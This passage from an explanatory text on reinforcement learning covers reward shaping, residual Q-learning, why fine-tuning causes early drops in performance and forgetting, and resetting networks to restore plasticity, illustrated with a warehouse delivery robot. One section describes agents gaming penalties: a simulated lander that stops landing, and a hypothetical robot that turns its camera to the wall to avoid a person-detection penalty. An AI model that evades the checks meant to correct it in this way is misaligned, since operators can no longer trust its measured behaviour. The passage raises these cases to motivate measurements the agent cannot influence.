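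Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial values are higher by Φ(s). An operator can therefore avoid the disturbance by subtracting Φ(s) from all the stored values in each state when the shaping begins. For the robot, that means setting the estimates to 3 and 1 by hand. The proof covers agents that keep their values in a table, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it extends to neural networks.

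### Adding a reward without knowing the old one

In the cases so far, the operator knew the old reward. Often the operator doesn't, for example when a supplier provides only the finished policy, or when the agent learned by imitating human drivers and never had an explicit reward. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) regard requirements that nobody considered during training as one of the main obstacles to using learned policies in the real world.

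Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, showed how to add a reward to such a policy. They assume that the old policy π is a softmax over its action values at some temperature T. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

T ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − T ln Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum in the formula's denominator. The last term is the same for every action in a state, so the policy's probabilities reveal its action values up to a constant. A robot that takes the aisle on 88% of trips at temperature 1 must value it 2 points above the outer route, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. Whether the values are 6 and 4 or 106 and 104 is impossible to tell.

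If V(s) stands for T ln Z(s), the right-hand side above equals the old reward plus the average of γV(s′) − V(s) over possible next states. This is the old reward with potential-based shaping, where V is the potential. Such shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the operator can use the logarithm of the old policy in place of the unknown reward.

The agent then has to learn only a residual value, Q_R, which covers the new reward and its consequences:

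Q_R(s,a) = r_new(s,a) + γ E[ T ln Σ exp( (Q_R(s′,b) + w ln π(b|s′)) / T ) ]

Here r_new is the added reward, E is an average over possible next states s′, the sum runs over all actions b in that state, and T is now the temperature of the new policy. The weight w sets how much the old behaviour counts. The new policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp( (Q_R(s,a) + w ln π(a|s)) / T )

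For the robot, suppose T = w = 1 and the new reward is −3 for the aisle. Each trip is a single choice with nothing after it, so Q_R is −3 for the aisle and 0 for the outer route. Multiplying the old probabilities by exp(−3) and exp(0) gives 0.044 and 0.119, so the robot takes the aisle on 27% of trips. A softmax over the true new values, 3 and 4, gives the same answer, but the first calculation didn't need the old values, 6 and 4. Halving w reduces the aisle's share to 12%.

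The method needs the old policy's action probabilities, a new reward that the operator can compute, and either experience to train on or a model of the environment to plan with. Someone also has to tune w, because the old policy's temperature is usually unknown. The old policy must also give every action some probability. If the robot had always taken the aisle, ln π for the outer route would be minus infinity, and no finite penalty could make it go round the outside. Because of the softmax assumption, the method also treats the old policy's mistakes as preferences and tends to preserve them.

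Pronovost and colleagues connect residual Q-learning to a more familiar technique, fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the existing behaviour. When w equals T, residual Q-learning finds the policy that maximises the new reward minus w times the KL divergence from the old policy.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested the method on two standard control problems and on simulated motorway driving and parking. In the parking task, they added a rule against touching the boundaries of the parking slots. According to their project page, a car using a policy trained by reinforcement learning switched to a completely different path that avoided the boundaries. A second policy, trained by imitation, had been failing to stop inside the slot but did so with the extra rule.

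*Residual-MPPI* (2024) describes a later version that plans instead of training a new policy. It learns a model of how the agent's body moves and uses it to look for actions that suit both the old policy and the new reward. On three simulated walking and running robots, planning with 2,000 steps of data earned total rewards comparable to those of residual training with 4 million, though residual training generally did better. Planning is an exception to the rule about frozen agents, because the new reward affects the chosen actions while the old policy's weights stay fixed.

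### Learning which actions to penalise

To write a penalty, someone has to define the fault, which can be harder than recognising it. Carmel and Katz's 2023 method needs only examples. People label recorded pairs of states and actions as desirable or undesirable, and a program fits a decision tree to the labels. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that engineers can read and correct. The agent then trains again, and whenever the tree classifies its action as undesirable, the software multiplies a positive reward by a factor below 1 or divides a negative reward by the same factor. With a factor of 0.5, a reward of 6 becomes 3 and a reward of −1 becomes −2. A reward of zero doesn't change, so this penalty can miss faults that occur when the reward is zero.

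The method was tried on the game Snake, a set of traffic lights, and Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over a network.

| System | Penalised behaviour | Fall in its frequency | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Sending less data although the network is clear | About 60% | No loss, some gains | Up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Green for empty lanes while others are jammed | 89.4% | Gain | About 11% per episode |
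| Snake | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | About 1.5% loss | About 1% |

These are large reductions for little or no lost reward, but the tests were fairly easy. Wasting a green light is bad under the traffic agent's original reward too, so the penalty discouraged something the agent already had reason to avoid. The warehouse operator's case is harder because the old reward favours the behaviour the penalty discourages. The labels were also unusually clean. Carmel and Katz identified Aurora's undesirable actions partly by checking whether a measure of network congestion was below 1.2, and the tree learned thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2 from about 22,000 labelled examples. People labelling a fault they can't define would disagree more often.

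The extra training time, given as a percentage, also comes on top of a full training run, because Carmel and Katz trained the agents again and didn't show that a short round of fine-tuning would be enough. They recommend training several models with different factors and keeping the best. For Aurora, they trained five models for each of nine factors, one of which left the reward unchanged.

### Satisfying a penalty in the wrong way

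A penalty discourages one behaviour without specifying what to do instead, so an agent may find an alternative that the operator likes even less. In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and the agent lost a point for each stop. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. It had no reward for landing, unlike the lander in Wang and Vinel's experiment, so more exploration would not have helped.

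Pronovost and colleagues explain this by considering all the policies that never incur the penalty. If the supervisor objects to every action except the best one, only the best policy is left. But if the supervisor objects to a single bad action in a single state, a huge number of policies remain, many of them useless, and the agent needs some other way to choose among them. Their agent had already partly learned to land. It used residual Q-learning to stay close to its old policy, and it learned to land without being stopped. This approach depends on the old policy being good at the parts of the task that the penalty doesn't cover.

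The robot's penalty could have a similar loophole. If it applied only when the robot's camera detected a person in the aisle, the robot could avoid it by taking the outer route or by driving through the aisle with the camera facing the wall. An operator who counted only penalised trips couldn't tell these apart, just as a count of stops would have made the hovering lander look like a success. Carmel and Katz measured the agents' reward as well as the frequency of bad actions, which would have revealed an agent that stopped doing its job. To catch the robot driving with its camera to the wall, the operator would need a measurement that the robot can't influence, such as one from a sensor mounted in the aisle.

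## Why does fine-tuning often make an agent worse before it gets better?

Fine-tuning continues an agent's training from its current weights. The agent keeps much of what it has learned, so it usually needs far less new experience than an agent trained from scratch. But an agent fine-tuned while deployed often gets worse before it improves, and it can permanently lose some skills.

### How much experience fine-tuning saves

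Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Never Stop Learning*, measured the saving on a robot arm that used a camera to pick objects out of a bin. The arm had learned from 580,000 recorded grasps and then 28,000 live practice grasps, and it succeeded in 86% of attempts on six difficult objects. The researchers then made five changes to its surroundings, its gripper or the objects, each severe enough to cause failures. Moving the gripper 5 cm sideways made no difference, for instance, so they moved it 10 cm.

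For each change, the arm attempted up to 800 grasps with its old policy. This took about eight hours and produced less than 0.2% as much data as the original training. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the network on equal amounts of old and new experience and tested it on the arm. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a network with random starting weights. The table shows the share of grasps that succeeded.

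| Change | Old policy | Fine-tuned, 25 grasps | 100 grasps | 200 grasps | 800 grasps | Random start, 800 grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard under the objects | 50% | 67% | 71% | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Harsh lighting | 32% | 23% | 52% | 44% | 63% | 4% |
| Gripper 1 cm longer | 75% | 93% | 80% | 51% | 69% | 0% |
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 43% | 73% | 60% | 56% | 98% | 37% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 65% | 65% | 66% | 27% |

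With 800 grasps, fine-tuning beat the old policy under four of the five changes, while the network with random weights never matched it. Starting from a network trained to recognise photographs helped little, and success rates ranged from 0% to 47%.

With fewer grasps, the results were erratic. The arm with the longer gripper succeeded 93% of the time after 25 grasps but only 51% of the time after 200. Each percentage comes from at least 50 attempts, so chance could easily explain a gap of ten points but not one of forty.

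One likely cause is overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to a small set of examples. In a test with 400 grasps, performance rose for about 500,000 weight updates, then fell below the old policy's level and never recovered. Overfitting can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new things later. When a network trains on recordings, there is no warning of overfitting, because the arm doesn't try the new policy until training has finished. The same delay means a half-trained policy never controls the arm.

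*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a single policy shared by 16 two-armed robots. The eight tasks were four kinds of grocery restocking and four longer jobs, such as making tea, that took three to five minutes. After learning to imitate people, the policy had an average success rate of 76%. Reinforcement learning on 652.5 hours of recordings, about a third of which showed failures, raised this to 88%. The robots then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, while a central computer updated the policy and sent them new versions. The average success rate rose to 95% across all tasks, and from 79% to 91% on the longer jobs.

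The robots earned partial credit for each step of the longer jobs, so 95% isn't the share of jobs they finished without a mistake. People also stepped in to correct the robots during practice, and the method doesn't explicitly model safety. The scores come from before and after the four hours, so a temporary drop in between wouldn't show up in them.

### How one unfamiliar state can cause a drop

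Recordings never include every state and action. The agent's network still assigns values to the missing ones, and these can be far too high. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, attribute the early drop in performance largely to these overestimates.

Suppose the delivery robot learned from recordings that never showed the yard behind the warehouse. Crossing the yard is really worth 2 points, but the network values it at 9. It values leaving through the yard door at 5.9, just below the aisle's 6. Like many agents, this robot updates its estimates after every step instead of waiting for the end of the trip. In place of the rewards still to come, it uses its best estimate for the next state:

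new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward + best value in next state − old value)

One day the robot explores and goes through the yard door. It loses 1 point for the step and reaches a yard apparently worth 9, so the door's value moves a tenth of the way from 5.9 to 8, to 6.11. This is higher than the aisle's value, so the robot starts using the door on purpose.

Each crossing brings the yard's value closer to 2, but the door's value keeps rising for two more trips, to a peak of 6.27, because the yard's value is still too high. The door's value falls below 6 only after seven trips through the yard, and the robot then goes back to the aisle. Each of those seven trips earned 1 point instead of 6.

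In a neural network the damage can spread further, because an update to one value also changes others. But the operator can't simply forbid unfamiliar actions, because if the yard had really been a shortcut worth 9 points, the robot would have discovered it in the same way.

Values can also be too low. Some training methods guard against overestimates by giving low values to actions missing from the recordings. The agent may then take a good action, arrive in a slightly unfamiliar state and find only low values there, which drag down its estimate of the good action. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call this a "downward spiral". When they fine-tuned agents in a simulated kitchen task without the agents' old recordings, the success rate with two standard methods fell almost to zero immediately and never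 recovered.

### Avoiding the drop or learning quickly

Wang, White and White measure the drop as

(lowest return during fine-tuning − return of the old policy) / return of the old policy

For the delivery robot, this is (1 − 6)/6, or −83%. The measure records only the worst result, so a drop that lasts for one episode counts as much as one that lasts for weeks. A single unlucky episode also counts, even if the policy hasn't changed. This strictness makes sense for some systems. One of their examples is a controller for a hospital's heating, which must not make patients uncomfortable while it learns to save energy.

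The first experiments tested three published methods that should limit the drop. They started with nearly perfect policies in two simulated environments, one with a walking robot and one with a running robot. One method keeps a fixed copy of the old policy and chooses between its actions and the new policy's. Another penalises KL divergence as the policy changes, and a third combines the value estimates of ten networks. Each method made performance worse in at least one of the two environments.

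When soft actor-critic, a widely used method that explores freely and doesn't limit how far the policy can move, was used for fine-tuning, performance in two of three environments fell almost to the level of random actions before it recovered. In the third, the drop was larger when the starting policy was better.

A more cautious method, InAC, gives no probability to actions that are missing from the recordings. It largely prevented the drop, but it learned more slowly than soft actor-critic when the starting policy was mediocre. Operators often fine-tune an agent because its policy is mediocre, so this slowness is a serious drawback.

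In an older method called Jump-Start, the old policy controls the beginning of each episode and a new policy takes over for the last few steps. If performance holds up, the new policy takes over earlier. Starting with the last steps limits the harm from the new policy's mistakes, since a mistake near the start can put the agent in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode.

The difficulty is deciding when to hand over more steps. Jump-Start compares recent returns with the best so far, and the operator has to choose how large a shortfall to tolerate. Good starting policies needed a low tolerance and mediocre ones a high tolerance. Finding the right setting takes trial runs on the live system, which risk the drop in performance that the method is meant to prevent.

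Wang, White and White therefore developed Automatic Jump-Start. It uses recorded experience to estimate how well the old and new policies would perform together, then decides how many steps to hand over to the new one. It also keeps improving the old policy with InAC. They tested it on three simulated robots with three qualities of recording, running each combination 15 times. Its final improvement was similar to soft actor-critic's, but its drop in performance was much smaller and only slightly larger than InAC's. When the starting policy was nearly perfect, the new policy took over fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode.

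These results all come from simulators, and mistakes late in an episode can be serious. For example, an operator fine-tuning Wang and Vinel's simulated lander would want the old policy to control the final descent.

### Losing skills the agent isn't practising

A network uses many of the same weights in different states, so training in one place can change behaviour in another. Suppose the delivery robot's speed is w + c in corridors and w + d at the loading dock, where w, c and d are weights. It drives at 1 metre per second in corridors and 0.5 at the dock. The operator trains it to drive at 1.4 in corridors, which raises w and c by 0.2 each. The robot now drives at 0.7 at the dock, although it never went there during the training. Regular visits to the dock would have taught it to lower d, but without them the error remains and can grow.

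Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, argue that forgetting often ruins fine-tuning. An agent is most likely to forget the skills it needs only after doing well in earlier parts of a task, such as those for the later levels of a game.

One test used NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon. The starting policy had learned by imitating a hand-written program over 115 billion steps and scored about 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level, so early fine-tuning trained it almost entirely on that level. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score, which never recovered. Adding a KL penalty for departing from the starting policy raised the score above 10,000, a record for neural networks at the time.

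In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers trained an agent only on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game, testing it in Room 7 throughout. Its success rate there fell considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to rise after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. Replaying examples from the later rooms kept the success rate steady and improved scores in the whole game.

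The KL penalty that worked in NetHack failed in this game. It was calculated on the states the agent was currently visiting, so in the early rooms it pushed the agent to imitate a policy that had never learned those rooms.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated robot arm that had to do four jobs in sequence and could already do the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch, because the arm forgot the last two while learning the first two. With replay, it completed all four in 80% of attempts.

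These remedies can also preserve faults. If an operator fine-tunes the delivery robot to stay out of the aisle but replays old aisle trips as examples to imitate, the replay trains it to keep entering the aisle. The operator has to separate the states where the old behaviour is still right from those where it isn't, which Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult.

### What the remedies cost

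Replay requires the operator to keep the old data, which privacy rules or storage limits may prevent. It also adds examples to every round of training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model with one old behaviour and one new one to show why even a little replay matters in supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce example answers. If all the training examples are new, the old behaviour's share falls to zero, even though the model can produce both. If a fraction λ of the examples are old, the share settles at λ.

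A KL penalty can work without old data, but the operator has to keep the old network and run it during training for comparison. The operator can instead penalise changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for the old task. This needs less computation than replay or a KL penalty, but in Wołczyk and colleagues' tests it protected performance less well than replay. An operator can also limit the change by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, such as a low-rank adapter.

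Zhou, Peng and colleagues use a warm-up phase so that they don't have to keep old data. The old policy first runs unchanged for 5,000 steps while the agent stores the resulting experience. The agent then learns from this experience and any it collects later. The warm-up provides data from the states the agent actually visits, which keeps its value estimates from collapsing when learning begins.

In a test on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes, the warm-up took 11 minutes and the learning 7. The arm went from 13 successes in 20 trials to 20 out of 20. A rival method, which started with a new network and had the old recordings in its replay buffer, still scored 0 out of 20 after 50 minutes. In simulated tasks, performance still fell at first despite the warm-up, but it recovered quickly.

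| Remedy | What the operator needs | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old data | More examples to process | Can slow later improvement |
| KL penalty on new experience | The old network | Running the old network during training | Enforces the old behaviour even where it is bad |
| Penalty on weight changes | The old weights and an estimate of their importance | Little computation | Protected performance less well than replay in tests |
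| Warm-up phase | The old policy and its value estimates | 5,000 steps without learning | Performance still drops briefly |
| Automatic Jump-Start | The old policy and recordings to train an evaluator | Training two policies and the evaluator | Assumes that late mistakes are cheap |

Evidence is mixed on whether replay helps. Zhou, Peng and colleagues found that continuing to train on old data slowed learning in the long run, and that their agents did as well or better without it. The grasping arm and the robot fleet both trained on equal parts old and new data. This difference may arise because Zhou, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each agent on the task it already had, while the fleet's policy had to stay good at eight tasks. A warm-up records only the agent's current behaviour, so it can't protect a skill the agent isn't using.

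### Does distance from the old policy predict forgetting?

Operators can't test a large model on every ability it had before fine-tuning, so a warning sign they can measure on the new task would be useful. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed the KL divergence between the old and new policies. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on four tasks: maths, science questions and using software tools for a language model with 3 billion parameters, and picking up a can for a robot policy.

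Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their ability on unrelated tests, while the supervised models lost much more. The researchers used no KL penalty, so something in reinforcement learning itself must have limited the loss.

The delivery robot can illustrate their explanation. Suppose it takes the aisle on 90% of trips, goes clockwise round the outside on 8% and anticlockwise on 2%, and the operator now rewards both outer directions equally. Reinforcement learning samples the robot's own choices and strengthens those that earn the reward. In the simplest case, clockwise trips stay four times as common as anticlockwise ones, so the robot ends up at 80% and 20%. The divergence from the old policy is

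0.8 × ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.02) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

Supervised training instead teaches the robot to copy its examples. If a person recorded only anticlockwise trips, the robot would always go anticlockwise, and the divergence would be ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9. Both robots would avoid the aisle, but the supervised one would have moved further from its old policy. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a common type of reinforcement learning ends at the closest policy that always earns the reward.

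In a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. These figures use the divergence with the old policy's probabilities first. The robot example used the reverse order, which predicted forgetting slightly less well.

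The choice of examples seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, the researchers used supervised training on correct labels that were as close as possible to the old model's answers, and the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits training on the model's own outputs with reducing forgetting. In a simplified setting, however, it found that supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the old policy favours only one kind of answer.

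Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study agents that keep learning from a replay buffer, so their result may not apply to the robot arms and fleet described above.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, they argue that earlier tests were too easy because some used datasets the models may already have seen in their original training, and others used a single narrow task. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent, varied tasks in turn, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. Standard reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting of the earlier tasks. A KL penalty calculated on the current task didn't prevent this, and it slowed learning.

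Their explanation is that the divergence has to be small on the old tasks. The delivery robot's speed at the dock changed while all its training took place in corridors, and a measurement in the corridors would have said little about the dock. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much average reward a model can lose on an old task:

loss ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the loss is at most 0.1. If the divergence is 0.01, the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible loss, so the formula guarantees nothing. It identifies the right quantity to control, but for long answers the limit is useful only when the policy has barely changed.

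Measuring D requires old data that many operators no longer have. Luo and colleagues therefore identify the weights that changed most during each earlier task and penalise further changes to them. This took little extra computation and reduced forgetting in models of three sizes.

Two smaller studies suggest that distance from the original model isn't the whole explanation. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, 2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skills than a supervised one, despite a larger KL divergence from the original. They measured the divergence on the old skills, where Luo and colleagues say it should matter most. But they tested only one model and applied reinforcement learning after supervised training, so it may have restored skills that the supervised training had damaged.

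*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models that had drifted almost equally far from the original, by one measure. The model trained on fixed examples kept 83% of its earlier performance, while the model trained on its own outputs, with feedback from a teacher model, kept 95%.

Given these studies, a low divergence on the new task is weak evidence that an agent has kept its old skills, although none of them contradicts the finding that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. If an operator depends on particular skills, it is safer to keep examples of tasks that use them and test the fine-tuned agent on those tasks directly.

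## When is it worth resetting part or all of the network?

Fine-tuning only works if the trained network can still learn. Sometimes an agent keeps collecting useful experience and updating its weights, but its performance levels off below what a new network would reach. In that case, resetting some or all of its weights may help.

The problem is a loss of plasticity, which differs from forgetting. A robot that has lost plasticity may remember all its old routes but struggle to learn a new one, whereas a robot that has forgotten the outer route can learn it again.

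### How early experience can spoil later learning

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed that agents overfit to their first experiences and that this damages their later learning. Agents with a replay buffer are especially prone to this because they train most often on the oldest experiences in the buffer. The risk grows with the replay ratio, the number of weight updates the agent makes for each step it takes.

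In an extreme test of the effect, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and its network was then updated 100,000 times on those steps alone. Normal training followed, but the robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps.

A second experiment ruled out bad data as the cause. An agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly, so the researchers gave its replay buffer to a new network with random weights. The new network's performance rose quickly and approached the best possible level, which showed that the first agent had collected the experience it needed but couldn't learn from it.

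### What happens in a reset

The operator chooses which layers to reset and gives them new random weights, drawn the same way as at the start of training. Nikishin and colleagues reset every layer in small networks that received joint positions and speeds as numbers. A network that plays Atari games from screen images also has to learn to recognise what is on the screen, and its early layers hold much of that knowledge. In the Atari networks, they reset only the last of five layers, and resetting all five noticeably lowered the score.

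Many agents keep a delayed copy of their value network to steady their learning, and the reset covers that copy too. The researchers also reset the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, because its running averages relate to the old weights. This made almost no difference, since those averages are replaced within about 1,000 updates.

The replay buffer stays, because the new weights have to learn from it. When the researchers emptied the buffer as well, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

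The 2022 tests covered three agents. In the table, an Atari score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level, while the movement tasks have a maximum of 1,000. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs, using the best settings found with and without resets.

| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Interval between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
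| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Soft actor-critic, 10 movement tasks | All | 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 movement tasks seen through a camera | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Resets raised the score in 18 of the 26 Atari games but lowered it in Pong from 2.1 to −9.0. In a task where a simulated cheetah learned to run, the agent already did well without resets, so they only caused temporary drops in performance.

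The replay ratio, or number of updates per step, made the biggest difference. Resets lowered soft actor-critic's score from 500 to 401 with one update per step, but raised it from 301 to 651 with 32. Resets therefore suit agents that have to learn a lot from little experience, such as physical robots, and can harm agents that make few updates on plentiful data. A single reset often brought most of the benefit, though some tasks needed more, and the researchers suggest three to ten over a full training run.

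### Is overfitting really the cause?

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the extreme experiment on a different task and examined the action values. The values became hugely inflated even for the states and actions the network had trained on, where an overfitted network should be accurate. The agents could often recover, but only after unlearning the inflated values, which took a lot of new experience.

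Rescaling the numbers entering the value network's last layer, so that the vector they form always has length 1, stopped the inflation, and the agent began learning immediately after the 100,000 updates. Across 15 movement tasks, the agent with rescaling did about as well with 8 updates per step as an agent with resets did with 32.

Other changes to the network have had similar success. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025), Palenicek, Vogt and Peters kept the size of the weights fixed in part of the network. Their method matched a leading method that uses full resets on 25 control tasks, with half as many updates per step. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large networks with most of their connections removed kept learning without resets, while large fully connected networks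 relied on them. According to a survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have generally moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards causes they can measure, such as inactive neurons and growing weights.

These results weaken the case for resets in new agents. They are less useful for an agent that is already deployed, because adding such a layer to a trained network changes its outputs, so the network usually has to be trained again.

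No single measurable cause explains every case either. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and periodically tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, but the decline began later in larger models. By the fitted trend, it would begin at about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion parameters. Weight size, inactive neurons and faulty attention patterns each tracked the decline in only some models. The models learned by predicting text, so the study doesn't directly measure what happens during reinforcement learning.

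Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied reinforcement learning and found that a language model's original training can act like an agent's first experiences. Models trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems improved mainly on the easy ones. Training on hard problems alone extended the range of problems they could solve, but after long training they began to fail at easy ones. Starting again from random weights avoided the bias in a small image-recognition experiment, but it isn't realistic for a large language model, which would lose everything it had learned in its original training.

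### The delivery robot after a reset

A reset is a poor way to correct a fault that comes from the reward. Suppose the delivery robot already receives the 3-point penalty for using the aisle, so the aisle is now worth 3 and the outer route 4. The operator resets both action values to 0 to make the robot change routes. The robot has no replay buffer, explores with ε = 0.1 and happens to try the aisle first.

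That trip raises the aisle's value to 0.3, so the robot now prefers the aisle and takes the outer route on only 5% of trips. The aisle's value soon approaches 3. After m outer trips, the outer route's value is

4 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ)

which is 2.98 after 13 trips and 3.08 after 14. At one outer trip in twenty, the robot needs about 280 trips to change its preference, and some 266 of them go through the aisle. Without the reset, it would have switched after 11 aisle trips.

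The starting values matter a great deal. If both restart at 10, every trip lowers the value of the route the robot has just taken, so it keeps trying the other one. The aisle's value after n trips is

3 + 7 × 0.9ⁿ

and it drops below 4 after 19 aisle trips. A robot that always takes the higher-valued route makes those 19 within its first 65 trips. High starting values make an agent try everything, however, and that would include the loading ramp where the robot tips over.

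With a replay buffer, the robot may not need any new trips through the aisle. Suppose the buffer contains trips by both routes, and the operator has subtracted the penalty from the stored aisle trips. Replaying one trip for each route raises the values from 0 to 0.3 for the aisle and 0.4 for the outer route, so the robot prefers the outer route before it moves. If the operator forgets to subtract the penalty, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot relearns its old preference.

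### Who acts while the new network learns?

Even with a replay buffer, a reset network acts almost at random until it has trained for a while. When Nikishin and colleagues tested resets with 32 updates per step, performance usually recovered within a few thousand steps. That is quick in a simulator, but that many bad steps could wreck a real robot. The researchers suggested training the new weights on stored experience before letting them act, or mixing the old and new agents' actions for a time.

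Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, keep several agents with a shared replay buffer and reset them in turn. With two agents, one is always halfway between resets when the other is reset. At every step each agent proposes an action, and the agent that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each proposal. The system then picks a proposal at random, favouring those with higher values.

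The safety of this arrangement depends on how strongly it favours actions with higher estimated values. Suppose the trained agent proposes the outer route, valued at 4, and the newly reset one proposes the aisle, valued at 3. With a softmax at temperature 1, the robot goes through the aisle 27% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a temperature of 0.2. In a task with a simulated humanoid, the strongest preference that Kim and colleagues tried almost eliminated the drops in performance.

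They also measured safety directly, in three simulated tasks where a robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The underlying algorithm was already designed to limit a separate safety cost, and the ensemble gave extra weight to proposals with a low expected cost. Ordinary resets slightly improved the robots' returns, but the safety cost rose sharply after each reset because the network had lost what it had learned about avoiding hazards. The ensemble earned higher returns with a much lower safety cost. This is the most relevant evidence for an operator worried about accidents, though it comes from five simulated runs per task.

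In an ensemble, a newly reset agent can still sometimes determine which action is taken. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) prevents this by alternating between two networks. The active network chooses every action, while the passive one learns from the active network's experience and a shared replay buffer. At fixed intervals, the two swap roles. The newly passive network is reset and learns until the next swap before choosing actions again.

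The table gives the average return over all of training, across four simulated movement tasks. Slow learning and sudden drops in return both lower this average.

| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 430 | 409 |
| Ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| Ensemble of two | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet clearly beat the other methods at avoiding drops, but its lead over the ensemble in average return is less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped in six of the eight combinations of task and replay ratio, and both exceptions were on the running cheetah task. A version of AltNet with two smaller networks did just as well, so its advantage didn't come from having more weights. Returns fell when Maheshwari and colleagues cut the buffer's capacity from a million steps to 400,000, so the advantage did depend on a large buffer.

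AltNet also worked with PPO, a common algorithm that keeps no replay buffer. In a 10-million-step test with a simulated four-legged robot, PPO learned moderately well and then declined. With AltNet, it reached nearly twice the score and stayed there, while ordinary resets made performance collapse. The passive network could recover because it learned from the active one's latest experience.

These tests measured returns, not safety costs. The passive network has trained before it takes over, but nobody has seen how it behaves in control. AltNet exchanges the networks on a fixed schedule. An operator could instead test the passive network in a simulator first and delay the exchange if it failed.

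### Resetting a little at a time

Another way to avoid a sudden drop is to reset only the parts of the network that contribute least. Several methods look for neurons that are nearly inactive or barely affect learning, and give those neurons fresh weights. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that even this is too abrupt, because the rest of the network has adapted to the old neurons. Their method moves each neuron's incoming weights a small fraction r of the way towards fresh random ones:

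new weight = (1 − r) × old weight + r × random weight

It also shrinks the neuron's outgoing weights by the same fraction, r, which depends on the neuron's usefulness, u. The method estimates u from how strongly recent training has pushed the neuron's weights to change, relative to the average for its layer. At the recommended settings, r is 1.5% for every neuron with average or below-average usefulness, but only about 0.12% for a neuron 20% above average. If training changed nothing in between, a neuron with low usefulness would keep half its old weights after 46 of these small resets.

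In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep running for 400 million steps while the friction of the ground changed every 20 million. McCutcheon and colleagues counted a collapse whenever the return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for 4 million steps. Their method had no collapses in 15 runs, and every alternative had at least one. With a threshold of 4,000, their method still had none, while ordinary training and each method that fully resets neurons collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, two of those methods also had none.

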